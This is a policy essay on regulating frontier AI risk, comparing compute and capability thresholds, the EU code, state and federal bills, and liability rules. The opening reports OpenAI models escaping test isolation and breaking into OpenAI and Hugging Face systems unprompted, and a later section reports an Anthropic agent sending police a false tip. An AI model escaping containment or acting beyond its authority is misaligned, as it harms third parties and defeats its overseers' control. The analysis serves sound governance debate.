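OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability. According to OpenAI, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

A bar that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered this. Better filters would not have helped much either, because testers have to weaken filters to find out what a model can do. OpenAI needed stronger isolation and closer monitoring before it knew how capable the models were.

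### Counting computing power

The simplest trigger is the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must test it, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a safety framework and follow it.

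A developer can work out before training whether its model will cross such a line, so it knows its duties months ahead. Officials can check the figure without running a dangerous test, and there is little to argue about.

Training computation is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse over time. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If a model just reached California's line in 2025, an equally capable model would need only 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026, well below that line, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ by 2028, below the European line too. A model can also become more capable after training if the developer lets it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total. Conversely, a company with inefficient methods may cross the line with a harmless model.

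Setting the trigger in dollars makes this worse. A House bill introduced days after OpenAI disclosed the breach would generally cover models developed with at least $100 million of computing power. The trigger ought to tighten as computing gets cheaper, but $100 million will then buy more computing, so a developer can build a more capable model before the law applies.

European officials have some ways to correct the errors. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, and it can designate a model below the threshold, partly based on how many people and businesses use it. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, beginning by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Ziosi argues in *Trust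 but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

Both thresholds mostly determine which developers must examine their models and write down what they find, and leave the safeguards to be settled later. A crude measure is tolerable for that purpose because a mistake means some paperwork for a harmless developer, but it would be a bad way to decide which models to ban.

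SB 53 covers the kind of testing that went wrong at OpenAI, since a large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. But the developer writes that explanation itself. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. It applies when loss of control causes death or bodily injury, or when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The breach at Hugging Face is not known to have hurt anyone, so whether it must be reported would probably depend on the second, much vaguer condition.

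### A common capability threshold

Capability thresholds follow the danger more closely, but each company writes its own. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

For misuse, the proposal first divides attacks into types and estimates the yearly harm from each type with and without AI. The harm that AI adds is the difference, summed over all types. To estimate how often an attack succeeds, the researchers multiply the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps worked. For example, an attack with four steps and a 50 percent chance at each succeeds 1 time in 16. If a model raises each chance to 70 percent, the attack succeeds almost 1 time in 4. Modest help at every step can therefore nearly quadruple the harm, and a test of any single skill would miss this increase.

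The estimate is then multiplied by a factor for how the developer releases the model. A public online service has a factor of 1, restricted access has a lower factor, and published weights can have a higher one. Suppose a model would add $600 million of harm a year as a public service, and the common limit is $1 billion. A factor of 0.2 for vetted customers would lower the figure to $120 million, while a factor of 3 for published weights would raise it to $1.8 billion. The developer could therefore offer the model online but would need stronger safeguards before publishing the weights. This improves on thresholds that ignore how a model is released.

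The numbers are still illustrative and not ready for use in law. Even the current level of losses from online crime is uncertain. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in 2024, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion worldwide estimate that Anterola and colleagues use. An extra $1 billion in losses would be only 0.2 percent of that estimate, far too small a change to see in crime statistics. A company fined for crossing the threshold could bring experts with different but equally defensible figures.

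The companies' existing policies also limit what a common threshold can cover. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's "High" level for hacking and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a shared threshold for that harm is feasible. But OpenAI's "Critical" level has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

For AI that automates AI research, the proposal uses the speed of progress instead of expected harm, which is much harder to measure. Officials would choose a measure of progress, establish the normal trend, and check whether a new model departs from it. But one unusually good model might be a fluke, and by the time two or three had confirmed the change, the acceleration would be well under way.

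Every capability trigger also depends on someone detecting the capability. A company may test half-heartedly, especially if reporting that a model has crossed a threshold would commit it to expensive safeguards. It may also make an honest mistake, as OpenAI did before the breach. A shared threshold would not have prevented that mistake unless it came with better tests or an outside tester.

### Following the state of the art

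The EU's code of practice avoids some of these problems by tying parts of the bar to the "state of the art", so the bar can rise without anyone rewriting the code. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act's duties bind developers whether they sign or not.

The code also requires developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. A signatory divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers, usually by capability, and explains which tiers it will accept, with a safety margin. If a risk doesn't meet those criteria, the signatory may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this structure, with a section on its "systemic risk acceptance determination" and tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

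This comes closer than most laws to limiting residual risk, but the developer chooses the limit. A company could choose lenient criteria, meet them and still formally comply with the code. METR (2025) published a sample framework, drawn mainly from the code, that companies can adapt. METR warns that it does not believe the sample is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A framework can evidently follow the code's format without reducing risks enough, so much depends on whether European officials are willing to reject a company's criteria.

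A standard tied to the best current practice also works only if people know what that practice is. If the company with the best monitoring keeps its methods secret, its rivals cannot copy them and officials may not know they exist. A developer that has already paid for an expensive safeguard does have a selfish reason to publish it, because it would like its competitors to have to buy it too. Publishing for this reason can raise the bar usefully, but it could also raise it in a way that suits whichever large company can best afford the cost.

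### Letting officials decide

New York came close to giving the decision to public authorities. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

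Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that no existing law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Publishing a safety plan makes it easier to spot when a company breaks its promises, but does little if those promises are too weak.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy proposal, would have the government set the safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to create a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required protections. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would be modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous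 germs. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as they do at large banks, and have full access to the companies' models.

This is the clearest proposal for a bar that rises with danger, and examiners on site might have questioned the isolation of OpenAI's tests before the models escaped. But AI models are harder to classify than nuclear facilities, which officials can sort by the amount and type of radioactive material inside. Nobody can measure a model's hacking ability that directly, and it can improve during training. Examiners would have to keep reassigning the level, using tests that companies themselves find unreliable. The proposal also calls for stronger protections on riskier models without limiting how much risk may remain at each level.

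The United States already has something like licensing, but without a published scale. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* called the result licensing in practice.

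The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). ARI (2026) complained that month that officials were regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that a government can raise the bar and lower it again within 19 days. Other developers can learn very little from it, because they don't know what Anthropic had to change, if anything. They therefore have as much reason to build relationships with officials as to improve their safeguards.

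A bar set by officials can also move when political priorities change, even if the technology has not. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that in 2023 safety was a leading concern for many policymakers and OpenAI openly favored licensing. The federal government later worried about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI. By the summer of 2026, it was blocking releases itself.

### What Congress might write down

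Three bills before Congress would give federal officials a legal basis for such decisions. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but no developer could release an advanced model without approval.
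- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make models meet government standards before internal use as well as release.

All three would let the government block dangerous models. The earlier bipartisan version of FRONTIER, from July, would have the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to judge whether they achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That phrase leaves much for the verifiers to decide. Because developers select and pay them, they would have some reason to find the level acceptable, but needing a federal license would also give them a reason not to be too lenient.

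Of the three, only SAFE could have required better containment, based on the government's own standards, before OpenAI's test. It would also let officials limit how quickly a developer's capabilities grow, or require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Most proposals raise the safeguards to match the model, but when no adequate safeguard exists, the only option left is to hold back the model until one does, which SAFE could do.

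The draft's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, Anthropic's newest model was Claude Opus 4. By the time standards written for today's models take effect, they could be as badly out of date as standards written for Opus 4 would be now.

Senators have considered another approach, in which an official would apply the courts' idea of reasonable care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September on talks about a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The duty could become stricter as knowledge grew, and the secretary could question a developer before anyone had been hurt. It would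 be less predictable than a list of required safeguards, unless the secretary published decisions that other companies could learn from.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that that draft would also override state AI laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants a federal law to override them because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. This would let a single state raise the bar for everyone who does business there, but not lower it below the federal level. A single national standard is easier to follow and easier to correct if it is too strict, but if it is too weak, nothing improves until Congress or a federal agency acts.

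Britain has not settled these questions either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British policy, including the lack of a definition of acceptable risk, a legal power to access models, and a power to stop them. It also has a section on stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

### Courts and the cost of finding out

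Courts can respond to a danger that no legislator foresaw, because reasonable care depends on the circumstances. But they need a plaintiff, a loss and usually several years, and near misses rarely produce a plaintiff or a loss. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its research agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications failed and the tip went to spam, so there was little to sue over. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that the White House then ordered the leading developers to disclose such incidents immediately. No court could have issued that order to the whole industry in response to a tip that went unread.

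Liability can also discourage developers from investigating risks, so Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

Suppose a test would reveal a flaw that causes $50 million of expected harm and costs $30 million to fix. If the company runs the test, it has to pay for the fix or face almost certain liability. If it skips the test, injured people would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have found the flaw. If they have a 1 in 5 chance of proving that, the company's expected payment is $10 million. Skipping the test therefore saves the company $20 million but leaves society $20 million worse off, because the expected harm exceeds the cost of the fix by that amount.

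Judges can reduce developers' temptation not to investigate dangers when other companies already run the relevant tests, but not when the danger is of a new kind. Ramakrishnan therefore wants outsiders to check that developers investigate. A legislature could also keep some research records out of lawsuits, but those records may be an injured person's only way to prove what happened.

### The mistakes each method makes

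All these methods can set the bar too high or too low, for different reasons.

| Method | Example | Speed | Predictability | How a company could game it | Too low when | Too high when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | SB 53's 10²⁶ operations | Instant for each model, slow to revise | High | Train just below the line | A small model is dangerous | A large model is harmless |
| Capability trigger | OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | Fast once a test finds the ability | Fair | Test weakly | Testers miss an ability | Few attackers could use the ability |
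| Moving reference | The EU code's "state of the art" | As fast as methods spread | Fair | Hide good methods or choose lenient criteria | The best methods are inadequate | The newest methods are unproven |
| Official's order | The withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Days | Low if the criteria are secret | Lobby | Officials lack expertise or will | Officials overreact |
| Negligence lawsuit | *Raine v. OpenAI* | Years | Low | Avoid creating evidence, or settle | Nobody can prove what went wrong | Jurors judge with hindsight |

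How much a trigger's mistakes matter depends on what it sets off. Suppose a model might be dangerous enough to cause $100 million of harm, and either more testing or a delay would prevent it. Testing that costs $2 million is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2 percent, but a delay that costs $60 million is worthwhile only if the chance is above 60 percent. An early, crude trigger therefore makes sense for testing and reporting, but blocking a release should require better evidence and somebody's judgment. If the possible harm is $100 billion, though, the same delay is worthwhile at any chance above 0.06 percent, and waiting for good evidence would be a mistake.

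### Making developers pay for all the harm

Strict liability avoids the need to set a level of care, because the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. The developer, like society, is then better off adding any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. If the next model is ten times as dangerous, the developer's expected liability is ten times as large, so its incentive to add safeguards grows without a judge or regulator changing anything.

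The economist Steven Shavell identified another advantage of strict liability. Under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to consider doing less of the activity or doing it somewhere safer. Courts seldom examine these choices, which Shavell calls the activity level. Under strict liability, the company pays for the remaining harm and takes it into account when it makes them.

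A hypothetical developer could sell a model to three groups of customers. The figures are in millions of dollars a year, and the safeguards are all that reasonable care requires.

| Customers | Value to the developer | Cost of safeguards | Remaining expected harm | Gain under negligence | Gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted banks and hospitals | 50 | 4 | 2 | 46 | 44 |
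| Other businesses | 30 | 4 | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Anonymous users | 8 | 4 | 20 | 4 | −16 |

Under negligence law, the developer sells to all three groups and leaves $32 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it turns away the anonymous users, and the expected harm falls to $12 million. Strict liability can therefore reduce residual risk even when no better safeguard exists. But it does not set a limit on that risk, because if anonymous users were worth $100 million to the developer, it would serve them and pay for the damage.

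Some disasters are too large for any company to pay for. To address this, Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would treat advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which carries strict liability, as blasting does, and add punitive damages after smaller accidents. Suppose a type of failure has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe accounts for $100 million of expected harm a year, which the company can mostly ignore because the catastrophe would bankrupt it. To make up for that, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident ($100 million ÷ 1/100).

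The idea is clever because it would make companies pay for a catastrophe before it happens, and it would give them a strong reason to take a warning like the Hugging Face breach seriously. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred, which is the problem strict liability was supposed to avoid. The award in this example would also be 200 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the damage will be constitutional, so a legislature might struggle to authorize it.

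The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill published in July, would make frontier developers strictly liable without requiring such estimates. It would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and able to cause catastrophic harm, which must include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, argues that injured people cannot prove carelessness when only the company has access to the evidence.

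The bill counts harm from a single event or over any 12 months. Since wider use can raise the yearly total above the threshold, a developer has a reason to improve its safeguards as it gains customers, even if the model stays the same. But the threshold also creates an odd incentive, because a developer whose model does $900 million of property damage in a year, and no other listed harm, owes nothing under the bill. At $1.1 billion, the developer is liable for the full amount. Ordinary negligence and product liability would still apply below the threshold. The computing trigger will also become outdated like the others, and it may exempt a smaller model even after that model has caused a catastrophe.

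Support for strict liability grew in the months after the breach. Kahn wrote in October that it was "gaining a lot of traction" as incidents involving rogue agents accumulated. The same month, a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The SAFE draft would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which the Future of Life Institute's bill would cover only if the damage became catastrophic.

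### When the bill is too large to pay

Bankruptcy can weaken a company's incentive to take care more under strict liability than under negligence. In the earlier example, where each $10 million spent on safeguards halved the risk, reasonable care cost $94.4 million and cut expected harm from $10 billion to $14.4 million. Suppose the developer could pay for only 40 percent of the damage from any accident.

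Under strict liability, the company would choose safeguards based on the $4 billion it might have to pay. It would spend $81.2 million on them, and the public would face $36 million of expected harm. The company's total cost, including expected damages, would be $95.6 million. Under negligence law, it could spend $94.4 million on reasonable care and owe nothing. That is slightly cheaper, so it would take full care. Negligence law gives a company an extra reward for being careful, which can outweigh the effect of bankruptcy. This advantage disappears if the court does not know what reasonable care is, as will often be the case with frontier AI.

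Bankruptcy is a real risk for AI developers. Character.AI, the chatbot company sued in *Garcia*, had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October, according to Kahn. A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, as Weil has proposed. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect safeguards and charge more for dangerous models. But they would limit their coverage, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

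### Open models and other people's benefits

Kahn's article also warns that strict liability could limit open-source AI. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights remains liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by versions other people have modified. Since the developer cannot update the copies or see who uses them, it might decide not to publish the weights.

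That would be a reasonable result for the most dangerous models, but the rule would work unevenly. American courts could probably collect damages from Amazon much more easily than from Moonshot in China. If Amazon stopped publishing and attackers used Moonshot's models instead, the United States would lose some useful open research and gain little safety.

Ramakrishnan objects that under strict liability, a developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Open models are an extreme case of this. In the earlier table, the anonymous users were worth $8 million to the developer. If they gained another $25 million of value that they did not pay for, serving them would make society $9 million better off, even after $20 million of harm, but a strictly liable developer would still turn them away.

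Supporters can answer that other dangerous industries also create benefits they can't charge for, and that a government can subsidize the valuable uses. That answer works better for vaccine research than for millions of small conveniences. The objection also weakens as the possible harm grows, because one model's uncaptured benefits would have to be enormous to justify a serious risk of mass death.

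Strict liability could also change who uses the models. Kahn's article mentions the danger that AI companies would move into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to do the work itself, so that it can control how the model behaves. The Future of Life Institute's bill could make this more likely, because it exempts the businesses that deploy models and cancels contracts that would make them cover the developer's losses. A small software company would be protected from ruinous claims but would have less reason to supervise the model it rents.
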